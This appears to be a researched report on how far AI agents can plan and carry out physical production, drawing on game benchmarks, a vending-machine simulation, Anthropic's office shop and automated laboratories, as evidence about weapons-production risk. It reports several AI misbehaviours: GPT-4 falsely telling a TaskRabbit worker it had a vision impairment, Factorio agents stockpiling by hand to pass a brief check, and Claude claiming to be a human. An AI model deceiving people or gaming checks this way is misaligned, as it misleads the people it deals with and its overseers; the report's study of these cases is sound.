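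The evidence that AI made the group more dangerous is weak. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reviewed the 93-page study and found no forensic evidence or AI company records to support the interviews. Juelich acknowledged that she could not corroborate several claims. She reported that former members believed AI had made them more effective, but she did not measure whether it had. She also did not claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not have carried out without it.

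Former members may exaggerate, or may credit a chatbot with improvements that came from experience or from foreign trainers. Jihadist networks had long passed on weapons and drone skills by the same routes, so if explosives improved after the trainers arrived, it would be hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. But members of rival factions gave similar accounts of training and special units, which makes it less likely that someone invented the whole story.

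The models they used are also old. ADF Magazine reported that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, while HSToday dated the training sessions to between 2023 and 2025. Either way, most of what they described predates the models in Anthropic's drone tests. The study is therefore better evidence that armed groups will organise themselves around AI than of what AI can now do for them.

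There are signs of similar use elsewhere. DW reported that researchers who study JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, believe the group has used AI to help modify drones. *When Boko Haram Learned to Prompt* (Juelich and Field, 2026) discusses how Boko Haram and other groups use AI for weapons design, tactics and technical support. All of these uses help people who already have weapons or the means to make them.

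### From one component to a whole weapon

The drone tests and the six operations involved most stages of the production chain, but none involved processing. Claude helped with purchasing in the Moscow case, wrote one component in the Yemeni and Russian drone cases, and helped investigate a failed test in Yemen. No model directed the assembly of a physical weapon, although people loaded software written by a model onto equipment they had assembled.

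No model linked the stages together in any of these cases. The Moscow buyer was not building a drone, and the Yemeni cell did its own testing. In each operation, a person carried information between stages and decided what to do next. An autonomous planner would have to do this itself, and many failures arise where one stage meets another. For example, drone software might pass in simulation but fail in the air because a supplier substituted a different motor. To find the fault, the planner would have to compare a purchasing record with a flight log. None of Anthropic's drone tests contained such a problem.

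Writing software also differs from directing a workshop because the model can both plan the work and do it itself. It does not depend on workers' skill or on how well they understand and follow its instructions. A model's success at producing software is therefore weak evidence of how well it could direct people who wind wire, pour chemicals or fit parts together.

Another reason for caution about applying the simulator results to other weapons is that some are harder to test than drone software. In a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, Steph Guerra of RAND said that nobody can test biology "end to end", because that would mean having someone build a biological weapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that researchers can easily detect an advance in AI's cyber abilities, while in biology they would typically need slow and expensive laboratory experiments. Drone software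 is more like cyber in this respect, so progress in the simulator is a poor guide to work in which each attempt takes days.

Anthropic expected access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. Better control software would hardly change the outcome for nuclear weapons, since Iraq's programme needed factories and thousands of workers. For chemical and biological weapons, most of the work is in processing, which neither the drone tests nor the four development cases covered.

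The inference is strongest for a workshop that already assembles drones from bought components, as many in Ukraine do. A model could do much of a scarce specialist's work there if somebody tested its software on real aircraft. The hit rates suggest that the best models of mid-2026 could write useful software for easy conditions but would struggle with camouflage or jamming. That is a substantial contribution to a conventional weapon, but the workshop would still need people to obtain the parts, build the drones and notice when a delivery was wrong.

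Researchers could test the missing steps with a harmless product by giving a model a budget and asking it to produce a drone that delivers a parcel to a marked spot. A technician would carry out the model's instructions but offer no advice. The model would have to choose and order the parts, direct the assembly, write the software and work out why the first version didn't fly. A good result would show much more about autonomous production than a higher score in the simulator, because the simulator gives the model an intact drone and a complete flight record after every mistake, and a real test might not.

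## Factories and shops run by models

Researchers can test much of the planning that weapons production requires without a drone or a workshop. They have had models build factories in computer games and run businesses, some simulated and one real. Because the products are gear wheels and snacks, the researchers can publish the instructions, results and mistakes in detail, which would be dangerous if the products were weapons.

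### One production chain in Factorio

Factorio is a computer game in which the player starts with raw resources such as iron ore, coal and water, and expands a factory until it can make a rocket. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) uses the game to test language models. The model plays by writing short programs. One program might place a drill on a patch of ore, connect it to the power supply and print the drill's status. The model reads this output and any error messages, then writes the next program.

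The *Factorio Learning Environment* website works through an example in which an agent has to produce 16 iron gear wheels a minute. Each gear takes two iron plates, so the agent worked backwards from the target:

$$16 \text{ gears} \times 2 \text{ plates per gear} = 32 \text{ plates per minute}$$

Each piece of ore makes one plate. A drill digs 30 pieces a minute, which is slightly too few, so the agent placed two. One assembling machine can make 90 gears a minute, so one was enough. If the furnaces keep up, the slowest stage sets the output of the whole factory:

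$$\text{output} = \min\left(\frac{60 \text{ plates}}{2},\ 90\right) = 30 \text{ gears per minute}$$

A second assembling machine would add nothing, while a third drill and furnace would raise output to 45.

The agent started with the power supply. It placed a pump, a boiler and a steam engine, added coal, and checked that the engine was producing energy before going on. It then set up the drills and furnaces, and put the assembling machine some distance away. When it tried to join the two sites with conveyor belts, storage chests were in the way. It removed two and tried again, but a third blocked the other end, and the belts connected only after the agent removed that one too.

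In this example, the arithmetic was easy but connecting the stages was hard, as with the toaster whose parts all pass inspection but don't fit together.

### Scores from 2025

Hopkins and colleagues used two kinds of test. In "lab-play", the model received a target product, all the machines it needed and 128 steps in which to build a production line. It passed if the line then met its quota during one minute without the model's intervention. The quota for solid goods was 16 items. The model had four attempts at each of 24 tasks.

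Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models, completed seven of the tasks and succeeded in 21.9% of its attempts. GPT-4o succeeded in 16.6% and GPT-4o mini in 5.2%. Even the best models struggled to coordinate more than six machines when a product had more than three ingredients, and a basic electronic circuit needs at least ten machines. Hopkins and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, which had 33 tasks.

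The models could usually correct a simple mistake in a program. They were much worse at working out why a finished factory produced too little. They tended to check whether each machine was running but not whether the machines were connected properly. They also often broke parts of the factory that had been working. In one run, GPT-4o made the same mistake 78 times in a row and received the same error message each time.

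In "open-play", the models were told only to build the largest possible factory, so they had to choose their own intermediate goals. Gemini 2 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 had built automatic production lines in lab-play but rarely tried to in open-play. Gemini made more than 300 wooden chests by hand. Claude was the only model that consistently spent resources on research, which brings no immediate return. About 3,000 steps into a 5,000-step game, the research gave it better drills, and its production score then rose by half. An autonomous planner has to make investments like this without being told to, and most of the models of early 2025 didn't.

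The developers tested newer models in September 2025, and some succeeded for the first time at the harder half of the tasks, which can involve more than a dozen ingredients. They counted a task as passed if any of eight attempts succeeded, which is a generous standard for judging a planner. Average error rates ranged from 23% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 41% for Grok 4. Almost all of Opus 4.1's errors came from being wrong about the state of the factory, and none came from badly written code.

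Many of the successful agents took shortcuts, carrying materials by hand and stockpiling them in chests instead of building a line that could run by itself. This can work because the final check lasts only one minute. In the gear example, the agent took 351 plates out of each of the two chests it removed, enough to make gears at the target rate for about 22 minutes.

The developers regard these shortcuts as a weakness, which is fair if the goal is a factory that runs unattended. But someone who wants only one working item can carry parts across the room, so low scores in this test may understate how well a model could plan a single small production run. A real planner would still need people to do the manual work these shortcuts require, which the agent's own character does in the game.

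### A rocket launch in 2026

The developers wrote in 2025 that the best models were "shockingly bad at playing Factorio" by human standards, and that they expected the game to remain difficult for the foreseeable future. They do not seem to have published scores for 2026 models. The newest evidence comes from hobbyists, who use their own software to connect a model to the game.

*Claude Plays Factorio* (2026) describes about an hour spent in April 2026 trying to get Claude to place a standard pair of coal drills. Six months later, Madden (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had launched the game's rocket after 13.5 hours of game time. Madden's software limited the model to a human player's reach and view of the map. Hopkins and colleagues had estimated that a launch takes about 10 million units of raw resources, and had been unsure whether even a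 person could launch the rocket in a reasonable time by writing programs.

GPT-5.6 Sol also repeatedly carried supplies from one part of the factory to another, because late in the game it failed to connect some of its production systems. GPT-5.5, the previous model Madden tried, had not managed to use conveyor belts at all.

The run shows that a language model can follow a very long production chain from ore to finished product when the rules are complete. However, Madden had switched off the game's hostile creatures, and a single success is little evidence of how often the model would succeed. The result also doesn't translate into a time horizon, because nobody has timed a skilled person on the same run through the same software. The model was on a low reasoning setting, so this may not have been its best performance.

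Minecraft, another game in which players make tools from raw materials, provides evidence on how agents divide up work. In October 2026, Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reported that four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon had taken 27 hours to kill the dragon whose death ends the game. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, the researchers assigned no roles, but one agent proposed a division of labour in the game's chat within about ten minutes. When the group lost supplies, the agents worked out why and wrote rules to prevent further losses.

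The four agents wrote and ran 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The two outlets' cost estimates ranged from about $520 to $1,620, so this much planning is cheap. This much trial and error would do far more harm in a workshop, where a fatal mistake ends the project or kills the worker.

Models still don't recover reliably from setbacks. A month earlier, Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reported on a 141-hour Minecraft test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system but spent several hours farming potatoes after a monster blew it up. The Gemini agents could rescue each other's belongings, which may explain part of the difference.

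### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) includes suppliers, prices and late deliveries, which Factorio lacks. The model runs a simulated vending machine over roughly 2,000 messages, ordering goods by email and telling a subordinate program when to restock. Each decision is easy, but staying consistent for months is hard because, as *AutoVend* (2026) notes, a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterward.

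Delivery times are a good example. A shopkeeper has to reorder before the shelf is empty:

$$\text{reorder when stock} \le \text{daily sales} \times \text{delivery time in days}$$

Suppose a machine sells 12 cans a day and the supplier takes five days to deliver. The shopkeeper needs to reorder when 60 cans are left, and then remember for five days that the new cans are on their way but not yet in the storeroom.

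In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived and told the subordinate program to restock the machine with goods it didn't have. When this failed, it searched for a support team that did not exist, emailed imaginary executives about a "critical system failure" and announced that it was closing the business, all without checking the delivery. The simulation kept charging its usual fees, which the agent called unauthorised. The closure notice is message 245 of 1,076, so more than three-quarters of the run's messages came after it.

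Checking the storeroom would have corrected the original mistake, but the agent assumed in all its later messages that the system had failed. This was the model's worst run and not a typical one, but a planner that can fail this badly over one late delivery would need someone to watch it.

Newer tests are harder. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) explains that Vending-Bench 2 covers a full year and adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. *E-Commerce Bench*'s own test has an agent run up to four online stores that share a warehouse. The paper also points out a weakness in the vending tests, where another language model writes the suppliers' replies. One run may therefore go better than another just because its simulated suppliers were more generous. Replies based on fixed rules and real cost data make runs easier to compare, but real suppliers can still surprise a buyer in ways that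 neither kind of simulation includes.

### A real shop in Anthropic's office

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench 2, also helped run a real shop. *Project Vend* (2025), from Anthropic, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The store had a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude decided what to stock and what to charge, but it needed people to fill the refrigerator.

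People had also made many of the business decisions in advance. The instructions, which Simon Willison quoted in a note on *Project Vend*, told Claude to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. They said that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and told it how many items would fit and not to order many more. Claude had tools for taking notes, searching the web and talking to customers on the office's messaging system.

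The shop lost money, and Anthropic later wrote that employees had talked Claude into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point Claude also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Being easily persuaded is the more important failure for production planning, because a planner that buys materials and directs workers has to deal with people who want something from it.

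Anthropic published the results of a second phase in December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had taken over, and the business had added shops in New York and London. The Decoder reported that the business had become profitable, though people could still manipulate the agent and it still made legal errors. AllMind's *Project Vend*, apparently an automated summary, gives a snapshot in which the agent had reached $2,649.20 of a $15,000 quarterly target, but this doesn't show how the quarter ended.

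The better models may not account for all of the improvement. Anthropic had also given the agent customer records, a better view of its stock and a second agent acting as chief executive. It changed the models and the tools together and, as far as its published account shows, did not run the old model with the new tools. A good stock record alone might have prevented some of the mistakes. For production planning, it matters little whether the model or the software around it improved, because anyone building a planner would use both.

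Project Vend tested how models deal with people better than the games did, because its money, deliveries and customers were real. It is much weaker evidence about manufacturing, because a shopkeeper buys finished goods and sells them unchanged. The project tested obtaining materials but little else in the production chain.

### Ordering custom goods and hiring people

A language model can't do physical work, so it would have to order parts made to its own specification and get people to do the rest. Both have happened on a small scale. In the second phase of Project Vend, a supporting agent nicknamed Clothius arranged custom merchandise, and AllMind reported that some of it was profitable. Ordering custom merchandise resembles ordering a machined part because the buyer specifies something that does not yet exist. But the printer already knows how to print, and anyone can see whether the logo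 is right. A machined part can look right and still be a fraction of a millimetre too wide, which the buyer will discover only by measuring it or trying to fit it.

The Moscow procurement system bought more than the office shop did, but mostly standard products. Neither case involved a model that designed a part, had a workshop make it, inspected the result and sent it back with corrections. Making those corrections would be a harder test of production planning than placing the first order.

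The best-known case of a model enlisting a worker dates from 2023. In a safety test of GPT-4, researchers from the group that became METR helped the model ask someone on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

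This shows that a model could deflect one casual question about a brief task. It would be far harder to hide a job's purpose from a worker who spends weeks in a workshop, handles the materials, sees the parts fit together and can talk to other workers. Planners of lawful products don't have this problem. Aum's leaders did much of the work themselves partly to avoid it.

### Agents on industrial equipment

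Engineers have also connected language models to production machinery. Xia's (2026) University of Stuttgart dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, brings together five studies of how to do this. The systems rely on a digital twin, a software copy of the equipment that is kept synchronized with it.

The twin describes the equipment to the model in text, including what each machine can do and what its sensors currently measure. It also lists the available operations, and when the model picks one, the twin passes the command to the machine. In a toaster workshop, for example, the model might read that the press is free and that a sheet of steel has arrived, then issue the command to press a case. It would not have to guess whether the steel was there, which is the kind of mistake that ruined the vending run.

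Xia reports that the prototypes carried out a high proportion of tasks and usually issued correct commands. But people had supplied most of what the models needed to know. They had built the machines, described them in the twin, defined the available operations and written the prompts that gave each agent its role. Within these limits, the model could choose and order operations and respond to changes. Xia lists as limitations that the system depends on precise digital descriptions and that people still need to step in when safety is at stake.

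An improvised workshop would have no such twin, so someone would have to create one before a model could direct the work this way. Models may be able to help, since Xia found that they could generate some of the digital descriptions and save a substantial part of the manual effort. A worker would still have to collect accurate information about the machines for them.

The field is broad, but much of it is at an early stage. The survey *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) cites projects on sorting materials, planning the manufacture of fibre composites and managing warehouses. The warehouse project's creators called it a proof of concept. Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* that researchers had no standard way to compare such systems. They proposed a simulated version of Blocksworld,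 a classic puzzle about stacking blocks in the right order. Many more things can go wrong in a factory, so even a perfect score would be only limited evidence that a model could run one.

### Delays, defects and people who ask questions

The tests differ most from real production in what people had prepared and in how quickly a mistake becomes visible.

| Test | What people had supplied beforehand | How the planner learns of a mistake |
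| --- | --- | --- |
| Factorio lab-play | Target, machines, technology, fixed rules and a guide with examples | An error message or production count, almost at once |
| Madden's Factorio run | The goal, fixed rules and software for playing the game | The same, though a poor layout may cause trouble only hours later |
| Vending-Bench | A business to run and simulated suppliers | Stock and cash records, after simulated days |
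| Project Vend | Premises, customers, software and limits on order size | Losses and complaints, over days or weeks |
| Stuttgart prototypes | Machines, digital twins, permitted operations and prompts | Sensor readings passed on by the twin |

Slow feedback would be a serious problem for agents that depend on trial and error. Hopkins and colleagues gave each model 128 steps to build a production line. If every step had required waiting a week for a new part, one attempt would have taken almost two and a half years. The Minecraft agents' 2,783 programs would have taken more than seven and a half years at one a day. Most steps in a real project don't need a delivery, so the actual delay would be shorter. But the agents in these games could make so many errors because each one lost them so little time.

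Factorio also has no faulty materials. Two iron plates always make a gear, and the agent can read the exact contents of every chest. In a workshop, a coil of wire may match its label and still be brittle, so the planner has to decide what to inspect and how many spares to order. Neither the games nor Anthropic's shop tested whether a model can trace a defective part to its cause.

Another difficulty is that suppliers and workers can refuse. The suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 try to overcharge the agent, and Anthropic's employees tried to get cheap tungsten, but neither group had reason to ask what the goods were for. A seller of restricted materials may have a legal duty to ask, and the buyer might need a registered company, a delivery address and someone to answer the phone to give a convincing answer.

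Like the drone tests, these tests are most informative about conventional weapons that a workshop assembles from standard parts, because a planner could have an almost complete written description of the process. They are much less informative about chemical and biological production, because no one can describe those processes as completely as the rules of a game.

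## Laboratories run by models

In an automated laboratory, a model can work on a chemical or biological process that nobody can fully describe, because it can try something, measure the result and try again. Robots handle the materials, so the model doesn't depend on a novice's manual skill. Models in these laboratories come closer to both planning and carrying out physical work than those in the shops, games and drone simulations.

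Machines that run long sequences of chemical steps date from the 1960s, according to *Embodied Science Agents* (2026). A self-driving laboratory adds software that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. This software is commonly a conventional optimisation algorithm, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). A language model can also read instrument manuals, write commands for the robots and suggest ingredients that nobody had listed. Its mistakes are more serious than they would be in a chat, because a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials. *Embodied Science Agents* still describes laboratories that need no human intervention as a "grand challenge".

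### Coscientist in 2023

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an early system that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to plan experiments and control instruments. GPT-4 could search the web, run code, consult the instruments' documentation and start an experiment.

In the main chemistry test, the researchers asked Coscientist to carry out two well-known reactions. It looked them up, chose ingredients from a prepared plate, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a pipetting robot. One command in the program had the wrong name, so Coscientist found the right one in the documentation and corrected it. The program then ran successfully, and chemical analysis found both intended products.

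People stocked the plate and moved plates between machines by hand, but they made no decisions during the test. In a simpler test, Coscientist had to identify three coloured liquids from light measurements, and it needed a hint to think about how colours absorb light. Boiko and colleagues called the system "(semi-)autonomous", which seems fair.

The researchers also sent a program to a commercial cloud laboratory, which customers operate remotely through software. The program ran, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample. A planner that checked only whether its commands had run would have missed this. The researchers concluded that cloud laboratories need automated quality control.

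### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a much larger study in which GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a common way to make proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients instead of in living cells. The test product was a harmless protein that glows green, so an instrument could measure the yield from the mixture's brightness.

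*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reported six rounds of experiments over six months. In each round, GPT-5 proposed mixtures, 78 to a plate, and software checked that the robots could carry out the design. The robots then made four copies of each mixture, left them to react, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes interpreting them and designed the next round.

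The six rounds used 480 plates and tested 29,527 different mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives larger totals of 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures, which apparently include plates outside the main rounds.

GPT-5 had a single number to reduce:

$$\text{cost per gram} = \frac{\text{cost of a litre of mixture}}{\text{grams of protein per litre}}$$

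The best previously published mixture cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams per litre, which works out to $698 a gram. The best new one cost $422 a gram, 40% less. It also yielded 27% more, which implies that a litre cost about 23% less.

Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. On one, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error, and every mixture contained only two of the ingredients it was supposed to choose from. The low error rate is partly due to the checking software. Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed, because some would fail the check.

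### The work people still did

Smith and colleagues wrote that people mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded ingredients and supplies. Those tasks involve a great deal of work. Of the 52 authors, 46 came from Ginkgo, and their listed contributions cover much of the production chain.

| Stage | What people did | What GPT-5 did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining materials | Bought ingredients and ordered bulk DNA from another company | Suggested more than 20 new ingredients |
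| Processing | Designed the DNA, made the cell extract and prepared the stock solutions | Pointed out that results were inconsistent |
| Fabrication and assembly | Wrote the robots' procedures, loaded the machines and monitored them remotely | Chose what went into each mixture |
| Testing | Made reference samples and retested the best mixtures by hand | Analysed the results and chose the next experiments |

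Several of the ingredients GPT-5 proposed ended up in the best mixtures. It also proposed various enzymes, but the staff left most of them out because nobody sold them. A planner working alone would have had to find another source, work out how to make them or change its plan.

Early in the project, GPT-5 noticed in the data that results from supposedly identical mixtures varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff found and fixed the physical causes by testing the dispensing by hand and changing several stock solutions, which reduced the typical variation to 17%.

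Staff also made the measurement behind the main result, the $422 figure, by hand in small tubes rather than in the plates the robots used for the search. OpenAI acknowledged that the project had needed human oversight to improve procedures and handle ingredients, and that laboratory work still needs experienced operators.

### How much of the improvement came from GPT-5

Performance jumped in the fourth round, after the staff had improved the DNA and the cell extract. They had also given GPT-5 internet access, a computer, fuller data and the paper describing the previous record. Smith and colleagues credited the jump to all of these changes together, and their results can't show how much each contributed.

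Some of the saving also seems to have come from decisions people made in advance. Cell extract and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the cost of the previous best mixture, and the new mixtures used less of both. But the laboratory's standard procedure fixed both amounts for every reaction, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose them.

GPT-5 did contribute, however. It had suggested several of the ingredients behind the previous record before it received the paper on that record. The fifth round used much the same approach as the fourth, yet costs fell and yields rose again. This suggests that GPT-5 was learning from the results.

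It is harder to say whether another method would have done as well. Smith and colleagues compared their mixtures with a published figure from another laboratory, and did not report giving the same robots to a human team or a conventional algorithm. In a small test in 2023, Boiko and colleagues let GPT-4 search tables of known reaction results, and it did better than a standard optimisation algorithm. They couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had seen the tables in training, though some poor first guesses suggested that it hadn't.

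Everyone who wrote the GPT-5 study was a current or former employee of OpenAI or Ginkgo Bioworks, which paid for the work. Ginkgo announced the results before peer review and offered the improved mixture for sale. The measurements may still be right, but an independent laboratory could test the mixtures fairly easily, and its results would be more convincing.

### What a model needs from a laboratory

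Ginkgo's laboratory suited a model because people had standardised it. Each instrument sits on a cart with a robot arm, and plates of the same format pass between the carts along a track. One program controls them all. GPT-5 could therefore fill in a form describing what each plate should contain, and software turned the form into instructions. The model never had to work out how to open a machine or carry a plate across the room.

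The ingredients also have to be in a form the robots can handle. A pipetting robot can deliver the wrong amount if a stock solution is too thick or leaves solid particles at the bottom. Someone has to discover this and prepare the solution differently, as Ginkgo's staff did.

The model also needs a result that an instrument can measure quickly and express as a number. A glowing protein is unusually convenient because its brightness indicates how much of it is there. With many other products, a laboratory would have to isolate the product and run several tests to find out whether it had made the right thing. If the only meaningful test is whether the finished product works, the model may have to wait until the last step is complete to get a result.

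Someone has to load the machines, repair them and check that each step was carried out as recorded. Language models still need this kind of human support in other areas of chemistry. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review, found that most work with language models on catalysts was still at the proof-of-concept stage and relied on narrow tasks, carefully chosen tools and substantial human oversight.

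### A laboratory that extends itself

A model that could set up the laboratory itself would remove some of these limits. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) describes one of the most far-reaching attempts. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and a description of the equipment, then works out which abilities are missing and tries to develop them.

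The system first builds a digital twin of the laboratory. People had to build the twins for the Stuttgart factory prototypes, but GPT-6 Astra can build much of its own from photographs and manufacturers' documents. The system practises robot movements in the twin, then refines them on the real robot using cameras and force sensors. It learned to open the drawer of an instrument designed for human hands and put a plate inside.

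In the main physical demonstration, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light shines on them. It wrote a program of 236 commands for a pipetting robot, then directed a robot arm through 19 stages of moving, sealing and loading the plate. The plate's glow over the next eight hours was consistent with growing crystals.

People had bought the chemicals, prepared the solutions and filled the starting plate by hand. A person also supplied the initial information and approved the plan. Bai and colleagues described one plate, so the demonstration shows that the system can complete such a sequence but not how reliably it can do so.

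In another test, the system found that a device had nothing to hold a vial in place, so it designed a plastic holder, printed it on a 3D printer, and used a robot arm to install it. Neither GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory nor Claude in Anthropic's shop found a missing part, made it and put it to use. But this system already had the printer and robot arms, and the part was simple.

The most ambitious demonstrations took place only in simulation. They included arranging equipment in a confined space, coordinating robots at several workstations and sending a robot between floors of a building still under construction. According to the paper, its method can start from an empty room, but all the physical tests began with working equipment.

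Bai and colleagues explain why the system still needed people. Some machines failed without reporting an error, so the system couldn't tell success from failure. It sometimes acted on assumptions it should have checked, and sometimes was too cautious to make progress. A person also had to resolve repeated disagreements between its agents. On a second laboratory platform, an operator had to help determine how far to lower a needle because the camera images weren't enough.

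The model was also too slow to think through every movement during a chemical experiment. Once it found a sequence that worked, it saved the sequence as an ordinary program that could run without the model and call on it again if something unexpected happened. This would be useful in production, where most of the work is repetition. A saved sequence could also keep working after its users lost access to the model, much as the Yemeni cell's simulation tools could keep working after the cell lost its Claude accounts.

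Bai and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system needs less human help as it gains experience. They named this as the next step, and it would be a good test of progress towards a laboratory that runs without people.

### Optimising one step and setting up a chain

GPT-5's task in Boston was like adjusting the recipe for a toaster's heating wire in a factory that already had the metals, the furnace and a machine to test every sample. That is valuable work, but GPT-5 did almost none of the work of setting up the factory, which means deciding which machines to buy, finding suppliers, getting each process working and making its output good enough for the next one.

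Mistakes also do far less damage when a model is optimising a single step. Each mixture was separate, so a bad one used up a few tiny wells on a plate and did not affect the others. In a production chain, a bad batch can pass unnoticed into later stages and spoil them too. GPT-5 could also test 78 ideas at once on a single plate, while a workshop with one furnace might be able to test only one.

The reactions were also small, totalling only about three litres across all six rounds at the stated volumes. Even at this scale, results varied greatly with the container. The mixture that cost $422 a gram yielded 3.04 grams a litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the smallest wells, probably because less oxygen reached it there. A model that has found the best conditions in a small well may therefore have to search again when production moves to a larger vessel. Aum's chemists never got from the laboratory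 to a working factory, and none of these automated laboratories tested that step.

The best conditions for one product may not suit another. When Smith and colleagues used one of their improved mixtures to make 12 other proteins, they detected nine, only six of which were in amounts large enough to see with an ordinary laboratory method. They thought some proteins might need further optimisation. The loop could do this, but each new product would require its own experiments and perhaps a new way to measure success.

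Automated laboratories are most relevant to weapons production in chemical and biological processing. A state or a large company that already had the equipment and staff could use a model to improve a difficult step faster. A small group would have to acquire and maintain the laboratory, which would probably be harder than designing the experiments.

### Agents, biological tools and cloud laboratories

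Besides laboratory equipment, agents can operate specialised AI tools trained on biological data, for example to design proteins. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief published in July 2026, considered what might happen when developers combine the two. Many of these tools require expertise in both biology and computing, but an agent could help people without it by choosing the right tool, preparing its inputs and interpreting its output. The Forum also worried that experts could use agents to design more dangerous biological threats than they could alone.

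The Forum expected that agents might coordinate several advanced tools across a whole biological workflow "in the near future", and thought that cloud laboratories could further reduce the practical barriers. It based this forecast on conversations with experts, many from its member AI companies, and the brief reported no new experiment. The brief cited a June 2026 RAND assessment that found agents could already do initial work in selecting and operating biological tools.

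Bengio and colleagues had already reported in February that agents could operate both biological AI tools and laboratory equipment, and that designs from such tools often fail in reality and need physical testing. An automated laboratory matters because an agent can use it to find out which designs work and improve the rest. But they noted little research on how much easier chat interfaces make these tools to use, and said some experts still regarded equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as major obstacles for novices.

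The two publications are consistent with the laboratory evidence. Agents can operate equipment and repeat a cycle of design and testing, but nobody has published a case in which an agent took a product from raw materials through every stage without human involvement. The Forum wants developers to find out how close agents are to doing this by testing them together with their tools, including on multi-step workflows. OpenAI has a threshold for biological work that a model completes without human intervention, and it said it would assess the biosecurity implications of results like those from Ginkgo's laboratory.

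Cloud laboratories could give a small group access to machines it could never buy. At Ginkgo, though, staff wrote every robot procedure, decided which ingredients to stock and loaded the machines. Someone trying to misuse such a laboratory would have to get a request past such staff, or past whatever checks replaced them as automation improved.

However, staff who see only part of a project may not recognise its purpose, as Aum's ordinary members often didn't. The Forum pointed out that AI companies face a similar problem, since signs of misuse may be spread over many tool calls and pieces of code rather than appearing in one suspicious question. It suggested extra authorisation, logging and human review for higher-risk work. Those measures would apply to a laboratory that cooperates but would do little about a private one running an open-weight model. The owner of a private laboratory would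 still need the equipment, the prepared inputs and people to keep the laboratory working.

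## The thresholds developers have set, and how Anthropic applied its own

A model that could run a laboratory that made a biological weapon with no people involved would meet the definition of a Critical capability that OpenAI published in April 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have also set weapons thresholds, but they base theirs on how much a model helps people make weapons.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that nine of the 12 policies developers had published by December 2025 contained capability thresholds. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models at its High level and during development for models at its Critical level.

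Developers introduced these thresholds voluntarily, but the law now covers some of them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice have to define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, even if a realistic test of the ability it describes would be illegal or too dangerous.

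### What the wording covers

Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern known and novel chemical or biological weapons, respectively. Meta's wording in the table comes from version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and Google DeepMind's comes from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2025. Amazon's is the 2025 definition that it tested in its study of written plans.

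| Threshold | Whose ability the model raises | Weapons | Stages named | Must the model act without people? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Known chemical and biological | Making or obtaining, and use | No |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Novel chemical and biological | Design and use | No |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Known chemical and biological | Creation | No |
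| OpenAI, Critical (first route) | Experts | Novel and highly dangerous | Development | No |
| OpenAI, Critical (second route) | Nobody's, since the model does the work | Regulated or novel biological | Full engineering or synthesis cycle | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | CBRN | Development, preparation and attack | No |
| Meta, three outcomes | Small cells with little or moderate skill; skilled groups with ample resources | Known chemical and biological; novel biological | Complex workflows, procurement, scaling up, development | No |
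| Amazon | Non-experts | CBRN | Production and use | No |

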